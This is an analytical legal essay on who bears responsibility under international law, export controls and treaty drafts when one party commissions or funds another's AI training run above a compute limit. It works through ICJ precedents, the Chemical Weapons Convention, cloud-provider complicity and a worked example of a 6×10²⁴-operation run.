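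In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained, armed and equipped the contras. It held that even a "preponderant or decisive" part in this, together with help in choosing targets and planning operations, did not make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. They would have been if the United States had had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. The contras could have committed the abuses without American orders, and the evidence did not show that the United States had directed them.

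By contrast, the judges attributed the attacks on Nicaragua's ports and oil installations to the United States. Latin American agents paid by an American intelligence agency carried out these attacks, and American personnel planned, directed and supported them. The other group also received American money, so the difference was who decided on the particular act.

The International Court of Justice still decided, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had breached its own duty not to intervene in Nicaragua by "training, arming, equipping, financing and supplying" the contras. It also held that sending them money was intervention but not, by itself, a use of force. A state that pays for a wrong is therefore responsible for the payment if a rule forbids that payment, but not for everything the recipient does with the money. This is why the words missing from article IV of the draft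 matter.

*Determining U.S. Responsibility for Contra Operations Under International Law*, a comment on the case, calls it somewhat questionable that American operational control remained to be proven, given how much the United States had done to create and supply the force. The objection has some weight, because a sponsor that can cut off funding at any time can usually influence what the recipient does. But influencing whether a group survives is different from deciding that it should commit a particular crime.

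### Tadić and the case on Srebrenica

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test in *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1999). Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was on trial for crimes against Bosnian Muslims and Croats in 1992. Some of the charges applied only in an international conflict, so the appeal judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army had been fighting on behalf of neighbouring Yugoslavia, which then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro.

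The judges in *Tadić* held that "overall control" of an organised armed group is enough. The state must finance or equip the group and also help plan its general military activity, but it need not order each operation. Yugoslavia met this test. When its army formally withdrew from Bosnia in May 1992, it left behind officers, troops and weapons that became the Bosnian Serb army. Yugoslavia kept paying the officers' salaries, the two armies pursued the same military aims, and Yugoslavia later negotiated for the Bosnian Serbs at the Dayton peace talks. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the judges still required specific instructions or later public approval.

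The ICJ had to choose between the two tests in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). Bosnia argued that Serbia was responsible for the genocide at Srebrenica, where the Bosnian Serb army killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys in July 1995. The judges accepted that Serbia had given the army a great deal of money and equipment and paid some of its officers. But they found that the army's own command had decided on the killings, without Serbian instructions or effective control.

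The judges rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility because it stretched the connection between a state and the wrongful act "almost to breaking point". They said it might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, which was the issue in *Tadić*. Effective control has therefore remained the stricter and better-established test for deciding whether a state committed a wrong through others. The judges also required Bosnia to provide fully conclusive evidence because the charge was so serious.

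The judges nevertheless held, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had breached its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide. Serbia had unusually strong political, military and financial ties to the Bosnian Serb army, should have been aware of the serious risk, and had not shown that it did anything to stop the killings. The duty depended on how much influence Serbia had, not on effective control or on who gave the orders, so it also applied outside Serbia's territory.

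Suppose a member of the draft agreement supplied nearly all the income of a lab in a non-member country, but the lab's directors decided on the forbidden run themselves. The three approaches could give different answers. Under effective control, the run would not be the member's act. Under overall control, it might be, if the member's officials also helped to plan the lab's general programme and a court was willing to treat a company like an army. Under a duty to prevent, like the one in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the member would be liable for failing to use its influence. But article I of the draft requires members to prevent development only "within their borders and jurisdictions", so it would be hard for a court to extend the duty to a lab abroad in the way the ICJ extended the duty to prevent genocide.

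### Help from one state to another

The International Law Commission has separate rules for a state that acts through another government. Under article 16, a state that aids or assists another state's wrongful act is responsible for that help if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. The help need not be essential. According to the commentary, the state must also have given the help in order to facilitate the wrongful act. The article itself mentions knowledge but not purpose, and lawyers disagree about which standard should govern.

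Article 17 covers a state that "directs and controls" another in committing a wrongful act. The knowledge requirement is the same, but the directing state is responsible for the act itself, not just for helping. The commentary takes "directs and controls" to mean actual domination of the other state's conduct, so strong diplomatic pressure would not be enough.

Both articles apply only if the second state itself commits an internationally wrongful act, which leaves a gap where the draft agreement needs support. A non-member is not bound by the agreement, so its government does not breach it by hosting a run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations. A member that knowingly sends that government $200 million for the run is therefore not assisting a wrongful act, and article 16 does not apply. Article 16 can apply if the same money goes to another member's government, so the general law is stricter with a member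 that helps another member to cheat than with one that moves the whole project outside the agreement.

The Articles on State Responsibility have no general equivalent of section 2(b), the American criminal rule on acting through innocent intermediaries, so a treaty has to include its own rule.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how to write such a rule. Each member undertakes never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits to a member. "Anyone" includes companies, armed groups and states that have not joined. The activity only has to be prohibited to members, so a member can be in breach even if the recipient has broken no law. For example, a member that pays for a nerve-agent plant in a non-member country is in breach even if that country is free to build it.

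Article VII of the convention also requires members to make the prohibited activities a crime for people and companies on their territory, and to extend those criminal laws to their citizens' conduct anywhere in the world. The duty on conduct abroad covers only "natural persons", so it does not require a state to prosecute a company for its actions overseas. But the article can still apply to a payment approved in the company's home office, because the approval takes place on the state's territory, and to directors who are citizens of the state, because they are natural persons.

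The United States implemented these duties through the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for regulating private industry under a treaty. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly assist or induce a violation, and this also applies to American citizens abroad.

A similar clause in article IV of the draft agreement would change the result in several cases:

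| Who is behind a run above the limit | The draft as written | The 2001 Articles | A clause like the chemical weapons one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member instructs a company in a non-member country | Probably a breach of article I | The run is the member's own act, so article IV applies | Breach |
| A member only pays for a run in a non-member country | Unclear | The member is not responsible | Breach |
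| A member knowingly pays another member's government for a run | The host is in breach; the payer's position is unclear | The payer is responsible for its help | Both are in breach |
| A private company in a member state pays for a run in a non-member country | Unclear | The member is not responsible | The member must make the payment a crime |

Copying the clause word for word would leave unclear what the assisting state must know. Few people would unknowingly fund a nerve-agent plant, but electricity, cloud storage and engineers' salaries all help a training run, and nearly all such support also serves lawful work. A member that gave a general research grant to a foreign university could find that it had "assisted" a forbidden run. The drafters could avoid this by requiring knowledge, or reason to know, and by listing the main kinds of help, as they already do for Banned Research. Export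 controls and grant rules already use "reason to know" in related settings.

### Blame between a cloud provider and its customer

Even with a well-written clause, responsibility can be hard to prove. Inspectors may discover that a forbidden run took place in a rented data centre and still not know whether the provider was complicit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) raise this question in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not been peer reviewed. They also ask how to tell whether a government was behind a company's breach.

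Baker and colleagues suggest making providers and host governments report violations. A provider will probably notice a breach on its own machines before an international inspector does. A report from the provider could indicate that the customer is to blame, while failure to report could indicate that the provider is complicit. The same reasoning applies to a government that does not report a run on its territory. Baker and colleagues describe this as a possible approach in a few sentences and do not test it.

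How strongly a provider's silence suggests complicity depends on how often an honest provider would notice a forbidden run. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 forbidden runs take place on rented chips and that the provider is complicit in ten of them. Complicit providers never report. In the other 90 cases, the provider notices and reports 70%, or 63 runs, and misses 27. The provider is therefore silent in 37 cases but complicit in only ten of them, or 27%, so silence is poor evidence of complicity. If honest providers noticed and reported 95% of the runs, they would miss only 4.5 on average. The provider would then be complicit in 69% of the silent cases, and silence would be good evidence.

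Several features of AI work could keep the detection rate low. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. But 1,000 H100s can complete a run at the draft agreement's limit in less than two weeks, and a large provider may have many customers of that size. Confidential computing also makes detection harder. Cloud customers already use this security feature to hide their work from the provider, and Baker and colleagues recommend it for protecting secrets during verification. A provider cannot fairly be blamed for failing to report work that the technology was designed to hide from it. A customer could also divide its run among several providers, none of which would see a breach.

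A provider that did notice may also have honest reasons for its silence. Its contract may forbid it to disclose a customer's work, or it may have told its own government, which did not pass the report on. Article X of the draft agreement partly solves the first problem by voiding confidentiality clauses when they would stop a whistleblower. Letting providers report directly to the Coalition Technical Body and get a dated receipt could solve the second. Without a receipt, the provider and its government could each claim that the other had kept quiet.

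A report is not conclusive either. A complicit provider that expects inspectors the next day has a strong reason to report its customer first. The customer may also have exceeded the limit by miscounting operations. A report made early enough to stop the run is much better evidence of the provider's good faith than one made after the weights have left the provider's facility.

The ICJ's judgment in *Corfu Channel* (1949) suggests a more careful way to use silence as evidence. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, killing dozens of sailors, and Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The judges held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines or shift the burden of proof. But because a state in Albania's position holds most of the evidence, Britain could rely more freely on indirect proof, as long as it left no room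 for reasonable doubt. The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying, because it had kept a close watch on the channel and experts found that lookouts on the coast would have seen it.

In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew about the mines and failed to warn approaching ships. The court did not hold that Albania had laid them or helped whoever did. By analogy, a treaty could make a provider's failure to report a prohibited run a separate breach with its own penalty, and treat it as only one piece of evidence of complicity in the run. An accusing state would then use the provider's power and network records, the number of chips involved, and any work its engineers did on the job to show what the provider could see. A provider that had assigned twenty engineers to a run for six weeks would find its silence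 much harder to explain than one that had rented out standard machines through a website.

The draft agreement already requires a member that discovers a run above the limits to halt it and report it to the Coalition Technical Body. This duty begins only when the member discovers the run, so a government that never looked has not breached it, though it may have breached its separate duty to prevent such runs. Under the draft, the provider is also less likely to be the first to notice a run, because the Coalition Technical Body would itself monitor every declared facility. A provider's failure to report a run is more significant if the run took place in a facility that the provider had never declared.

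The Executive Council, which determines violations under article XI of the draft, would also have to decide whether a government was behind the breach. Its decisions require consensus, and nothing in the draft requires an accused state to abstain, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Either could also block a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. However, each would have its own intelligence on the other, and article XII allows a member to take Protective Actions without prior approval. In practice, the United States and China would probably each rely on evidence that nobody else had tested to decide whether the other had acted through a company.

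## The tests compared on one commissioned training run

The eight cases differ in which link to the act the law required, what someone had to know, who had to prove it and who bears the penalty:

| Case | Link required | Knowledge required | Who proves it | Who bears the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought through subsidiaries | The buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in a listed country | The seller's knowledge, under section 744.23 | BIS, except that foundries must rebut a presumption about certain chips | The seller, and a hidden buyer that caused the violation |
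| Computing power rented abroad | A data centre provides more than 12 million TPP "to or for" a covered company | Knowledge, including awareness of a high probability | BIS, helped by a presumption if the data centre will not answer | The party that supplies or operates the chips |
| Ross's legal memos | The buyer's own copying | None | The copyright owner proves copying; the buyer proves fair use | The buyer |
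| The Lithuanian app and the LAION dataset | App: influence over the processing. Dataset: decisive influence and preferential access | App: negligence is enough for a fine. Dataset: none | App: the authority. Dataset: the copyright owner, according to the Hamburg regional court | App: both parties. Dataset: the research body |
| Irregular's hacking tests | A party's own carelessness, or causing the intrusion | Intent for a hacking offence, carelessness for negligence | The prosecutor or the hacked company | No court has decided |
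| EcoHealth's grant | Accepting terms that also cover subawards | None for breaking the terms | The agency; the grantee must then show that it is responsible | The grantee and its contractor |
| AI statutes | EU: having a model developed and marketing it. States: training it or initiating the training | None to have the role; EU fines require fault | The Commission or the state | The provider or the large developer |
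| The draft treaty | Conducting a run or permitting one at home | None for the run itself | The accusing state, though the draft assumes a forbidden aim | The member state, or the country that hosts the chips |

In these cases, payment alone did not make anyone responsible for another party's act. Funding is itself a breach only where a text expressly prohibits it, as the draft treaty does for banned research.

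### A run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations

Company A, in Paris, pays company B, an unrelated firm in Singapore, $11 million to train a language model. A sends B a training recipe that specifies 100 billion parameters (weights), 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training data, and the kinds of text to use. B rents 2,000 H100 chips in a Malaysian data centre for 90 days, trains the model and sends A the weights. A, B and the data centre's operator have no Chinese owners, and the chips reached Malaysia lawfully.

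Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers, the training compute is:

2,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

A can get almost the same figure from its own recipe. A common estimate allows six operations per parameter per token, so 10¹¹ parameters and 10¹³ tokens give 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Both companies can work out the run's size before it starts, so neither could credibly claim later to have been surprised by it.

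The run is slightly larger than those that trained two well-known models of 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They also give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. At that price, 2,000 would cost $62.5 million. A pays B less than a fifth of that amount for the model.

The chips' combined speed is 2,000 × 15,832, or about 32 million TPP. The run performs about 7 × 10²² operations a day, so it would reach the various limits as follows:

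| Limit | Does the run cross it? |
|---|---|
| 10²³ operations, the EU's sign of a general-purpose model | Yes, on the second day |
| 10²⁴, the ban in the draft treaty | Yes, on day 15 |
| 10²⁵, the EU's presumption of systemic risk | No, this would take about 145 days |
| 10²⁶, the California, New York and Illinois laws | No, this would take about four years |
| 12 million aggregate TPP, the US rental rule | Yes, from the start, but this matters only if a covered company is involved |
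| 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, the draft treaty | Yes, 125 times over, unless the data centre is monitored |

None of the laws in force described above forbids the run because of its size. To test the rules on a restricted act, suppose that France, Singapore and Malaysia have all made it a crime to knowingly train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations without a permit, and that all three punish accomplices as section 2 of title 18 of the United States Code does. B has no permit, and A knows this. Tests from data protection law or the law of states apply to this invented permit law only by analogy.

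### The same run with one fact changed

On these facts the permit law applies to B directly, and A is an accomplice because it ordered the run knowing that it was a crime. The data centre rented out standard machines and did not know what B was doing with them. Changing one fact at a time gives these results:

| Version | Tests that cover A | Tests that cover B | Tests that cover the data centre |
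|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Accomplice rule; influence; instructions; EU provider, once A releases the model in Europe | Permit law | None |
| A only pays | Accomplice rule, if A knew of the run and wanted it to succeed; a ban on assistance | Permit law | None |
| A only sends the recipe | Accomplice rule, on the same condition; influence, if A had a purpose of its own | Permit law | None |
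| A only buys access to the finished model | None | Permit law; EU provider, if B markets the model in Europe | None |
| A has its headquarters in China | As described, plus the US rule against causing an export violation | Permit law; possibly the US rental rule | US rental rule, if it knew whom B was working for |
| B showed A a forged permit | EU provider; a non-delegable duty; a negligence rule, if A should have noticed | Permit law | None |

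**A only pays.** Suppose A buys $11 million of new shares in B, which designs the run and keeps the weights. A has given no instructions and has no influence over the training, so only two rules could cover A. The accomplice rule depends on what A knew. If B's business plan described the run and its missing permit, and A invested so that the run could go ahead, the investment is ordinary criminal assistance. If A bought the shares because B had a good record of building chatbots, A is not an accomplice. A ban on assistance, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, could cover A in both cases unless it also required knowledge.

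**A only sends the recipe.** If A urges B to carry out the run, it "counsels" the offence, in section 2(a)'s words. If A wants to learn whether the recipe works, it also has its own purpose and has shaped how the training happens. That resembles the Lithuanian health centre's part in the Covid app. A researcher who publishes the same recipe in a journal has neither link to B's run, even if B follows the recipe exactly.

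**A only buys access.** If A subscribes to the model after B has finished it, A is like the customer of an illegal bar. A government can still restrict the supply of a finished model without blaming its users for the training. In June 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) described a US licence requirement on Anthropic that covered every foreign person, whatever their country or intended use, and called it unprecedented. A customer that had used Anthropic's Fable 5 model and had employees in Canada was asking a court to block the requirement.

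**A has its headquarters in China.** The US rental rule now applies, because B is using 32 million TPP to train a model for a covered company. It would apply even if Malaysia had no permit law. But the data centre has a contract only with B, which has no Chinese owners. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle an operator to information about its customers' customers. The data centre needs a licence if B says it is working for A, but if B lies convincingly, the data centre probably lacks the knowledge the rule requires.

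**B lied to A.** If B showed A a forged permit, A believes the run is lawful and so lacks the knowledge the crime requires. A still becomes the provider under the EU AI Act when A releases the model, because that role does not depend on what A believed. Under a negligence rule, A's liability would depend on whether A could have checked the permit with the authority that supposedly issued it.

B would find it harder to deceive A about the size of the run, because A wrote the recipe. Even a customer that had sent no recipe could get some idea of the size from the price. The fee is about $2.55 per chip-hour. At that rate, a run that stopped at 10²⁴ operations would cost about $1.8 million, so a customer paying $11 million for one should question the price.

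### Rules already written for AI

Two US export rules deal specifically with AI training done for someone else:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* added a warning sign for cloud providers to its guidance on checking customers. It concerned a provider about to help train certain controlled models for another company, and identified that company by where it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters.
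- The rental rule that replaced it, also from BIS, looks "through the direct customer", as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts it.

Neither is a general rule on when a principal is responsible for a contractor's training run, and nor are the clause on banned research in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues or the three states' definitions of a developer. The AI Diffusion Rule's warning sign indicated when a provider should be careful but did not make it responsible for the customer's conduct. The rental rule covers A only indirectly, as a party that may have caused a violation by the data centre. The treaty clause would cover the run only if the run counted as research, and the state definitions create duties to report and publish, not a ban.

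Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) uses principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. The chemical weapons treaty's ban on helping "anyone" would be the most useful part to copy for commissioned work.

### One link or several

A legislature could forbid anyone to direct or fund an unlicensed run, or to receive its output. This rule would cover A both in the original example and in the version where A only pays. It might also cover A as a subscriber, if access to a model counts as receiving its output. But it would also cover a pension fund that owns 1% of B, a bank that lent B money for an office, and a student who downloaded the weights after B published them. Almost everyone connected to the run would be liable, though most of them would have had no say in it.

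Requiring all three links together protects the fund, the bank and the student from liability, but it also lets A escape liability by dividing its role. One subsidiary could send the recipe, an investment fund could pay B, and a third company could take the weights. LAION kept its exemption partly because the exclusion required two links to the same company. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group "acting in concert". Under similar wording, a court could combine the links of companies that had planned the run together, though the regulator would have to prove the plan.

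The links need not count equally. A party that orders a run decides that it will happen, rarely by accident, so direction could be enough even if the party neither pays for the run nor receives the weights. People who know nothing about the training are much more likely to pay or receive than to order a run, so either one is weak evidence of responsibility unless the party also knew of the run beforehand or had some say in it.

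Even a test based on direction needs a clear boundary. If direction included all technical advice or support, it would cover the author of a published training recipe, a consultant who answered one question about memory use, and the data centre engineer who replaced a faulty cable. Limiting it to deciding that a particular run will happen, or choosing the run's main features, would exclude all three and still cover A.

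### Knowledge and strict liability

Under strict liability, A could not escape by not asking questions or by having B keep the incriminating documents. The regulator would need to prove only that A ordered the run and B had no permit. But the rule would also punish A if it had paid a lawyer to examine B's permit and still missed a skilled forgery. If the rule extended to suppliers, it would punish the data centre even if the customer had concealed the run's size and purpose. Data centres might then refuse small or foreign customers, who are the most expensive to check relative to what they pay.

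A rule requiring actual knowledge makes the opposite errors. It protects the deceived customer, the data centre and the passive investor, but it also protects a company that buys a model from the cheapest bidder and avoids any discussion of permits, unless a court finds wilful blindness. The broader definition of knowledge in US export law would cover more such companies than the *Global-Tech* test does.

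The two standards can also apply to different consequences, as in the EU AI Act, which requires fault only for fines. If the permit law did the same, A would have to report the run and hand the weights to the regulator when it discovered the forgery, even though it had done nothing wrong. A would pay a penalty only if it had been careless or refused to cooperate. An innocent customer covered by mistake would suffer less harm, because it would lose the model but keep its good name and avoid a large fine. It could still lose $11 million if B has spent the fee.

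### A duty to inquire with a safe harbour

Under a duty to inquire, a company is in breach simply because it failed to ask. A safe harbour protects anyone who has taken the steps listed in the law. With both rules in place, a company knows what to do before a run, and a court doesn't have to guess afterwards what the company suspected.

Katten suggests that data-centre companies subject to the rental rule check customers and their owners, get statements about how customers will use the chips, forbid resale to restricted companies, and reserve rights to audit, suspend or end the contract. A legislature could adapt this list for principals. The essential step for A would be to confirm B's permit with the issuing authority, since one telephone call would have exposed the forgery.

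Current US rules include the duty but no clear safe harbour. The National Law Review explains that a supplier's records of a data centre's customer checks help to show that the supplier had no "knowledge". However, BIS has not promised to accept those records. Another set of rules, for certain chip exports, requires an applicant to give BIS a list of remote users who are in any of eight countries, including China and Russia, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there (Federal Register, 2026). This requirement is easier to enforce than a general duty to be careful, because BIS can compare the list with the data centre's own records.

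Ordinary cloud customers would bear much of the cost. A few days of lawyers' time is a small part of B's $11 million rental contract. But a start-up that rents eight H100s for a weekend at B's rate pays about $980, less than a serious investigation of its owners would cost. A small company that asked sensible questions but failed to keep the answers would also lose its protection, even if nothing was wrong with the run.

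A principal can abuse a safe harbour by collecting documents it knows to be false. The law would have to deny protection to anyone who knew they were false or had an unresolved warning sign. Anyone who knowingly supplied false documents would still be liable, but a principal with only a vague suspicion might escape liability.

### Presumptions from ownership and from silence

A presumption based on ownership would not apply to A and B, because neither owns the other. If A owned 60% of B, a regulator could presume that B trained the model for A and leave A to prove otherwise. That is reasonable if A can give B orders and take the weights, but unfair if A holds its stake as a financial investment and leaves all decisions to B's managers. In that case, A could rebut the presumption with board minutes and proof that it never received the model. The presumption would not cover a passive investor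 with 3%.

A company that controls another through a trusted individual could avoid being covered. Law firms describe the rental rule differently on this point. Jones Day says it covers companies "owned or controlled by individuals or entities" in the listed countries, while WilmerHale says it covers companies with their headquarters there. Covering companies controlled by individuals would make evasion harder, but it could also include a Singapore software firm just because its founder lives in Shanghai.

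The presumption from a refusal to answer works better against a company that has something to hide and no plausible explanation. It also catches an honest data centre bound by a confidentiality agreement, and a dishonest customer can avoid it by filling in every form and naming a fictitious client. To catch fewer honest data centres, the law could let them answer the regulator in confidence instead of answering the supplier. False answers would still go undetected until someone checked them.

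Both presumptions should be rebuttable, because each relies on a fact only loosely related to the run. They are least suitable for users of published models. A company that downloads B's weights from a public site has no ownership tie to B, and if it ignores a stranger's questions about why it downloaded them, its silence doesn't suggest that it ordered the training.

### A minimum size

A minimum size would exempt most cloud customers from the rule, but it is hard to decide where to set it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares proposed limits that differ by a factor of 10,000. Miotti and Wasil suggest 10²¹ operations, Bilge 10²³, Trager and others 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The 2,000 chips in the example would pass the lowest limit in about 21 minutes but would not reach the highest in 90 days.

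A small laboratory with 16 H100s running at the same speed would pass 10²¹ operations in less than two days, 10²² in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in five years. The law would therefore cover many university projects if the limit were 10²¹, but almost none if it were 10²⁴.

As methods improve, developers can train more capable models without exceeding a high limit. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with 10²⁴ operations to become more capable, potentially much more capable, before any agreement takes effect, so they allow members to change the thresholds. Miotti and Wasil would have members review the thresholds in their proposal at least once a year. A number fixed in a statute would be harder to update. But if an agency could change it with immediate effect, a company's half-finished run might become illegal.

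A limit on the number of chips has a different weakness, which is that a developer can avoid it by using fewer chips for longer. Suppose A is in China and B wants to stay below the rental rule's threshold. B could rent 757 H100s instead of 2,000 and finish the same training in 238 days instead of 90. The data centre would need no licence under that rule, though the model would be the same. A limit on operations would still apply, because the slower run uses the same number of them.

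The data centre's operator, however, cannot count a customer's operations exactly without looking at the customer's work. It knows that 2,000 H100s at their top 16-bit speed could perform at most about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which is well above the permit law's limit. It does not know whether B used them to train one model, train fifty small ones or answer questions from the public with a model that somebody else had published. The bill would be the same in all three cases, so the operator would have to ask B what the chips were for.
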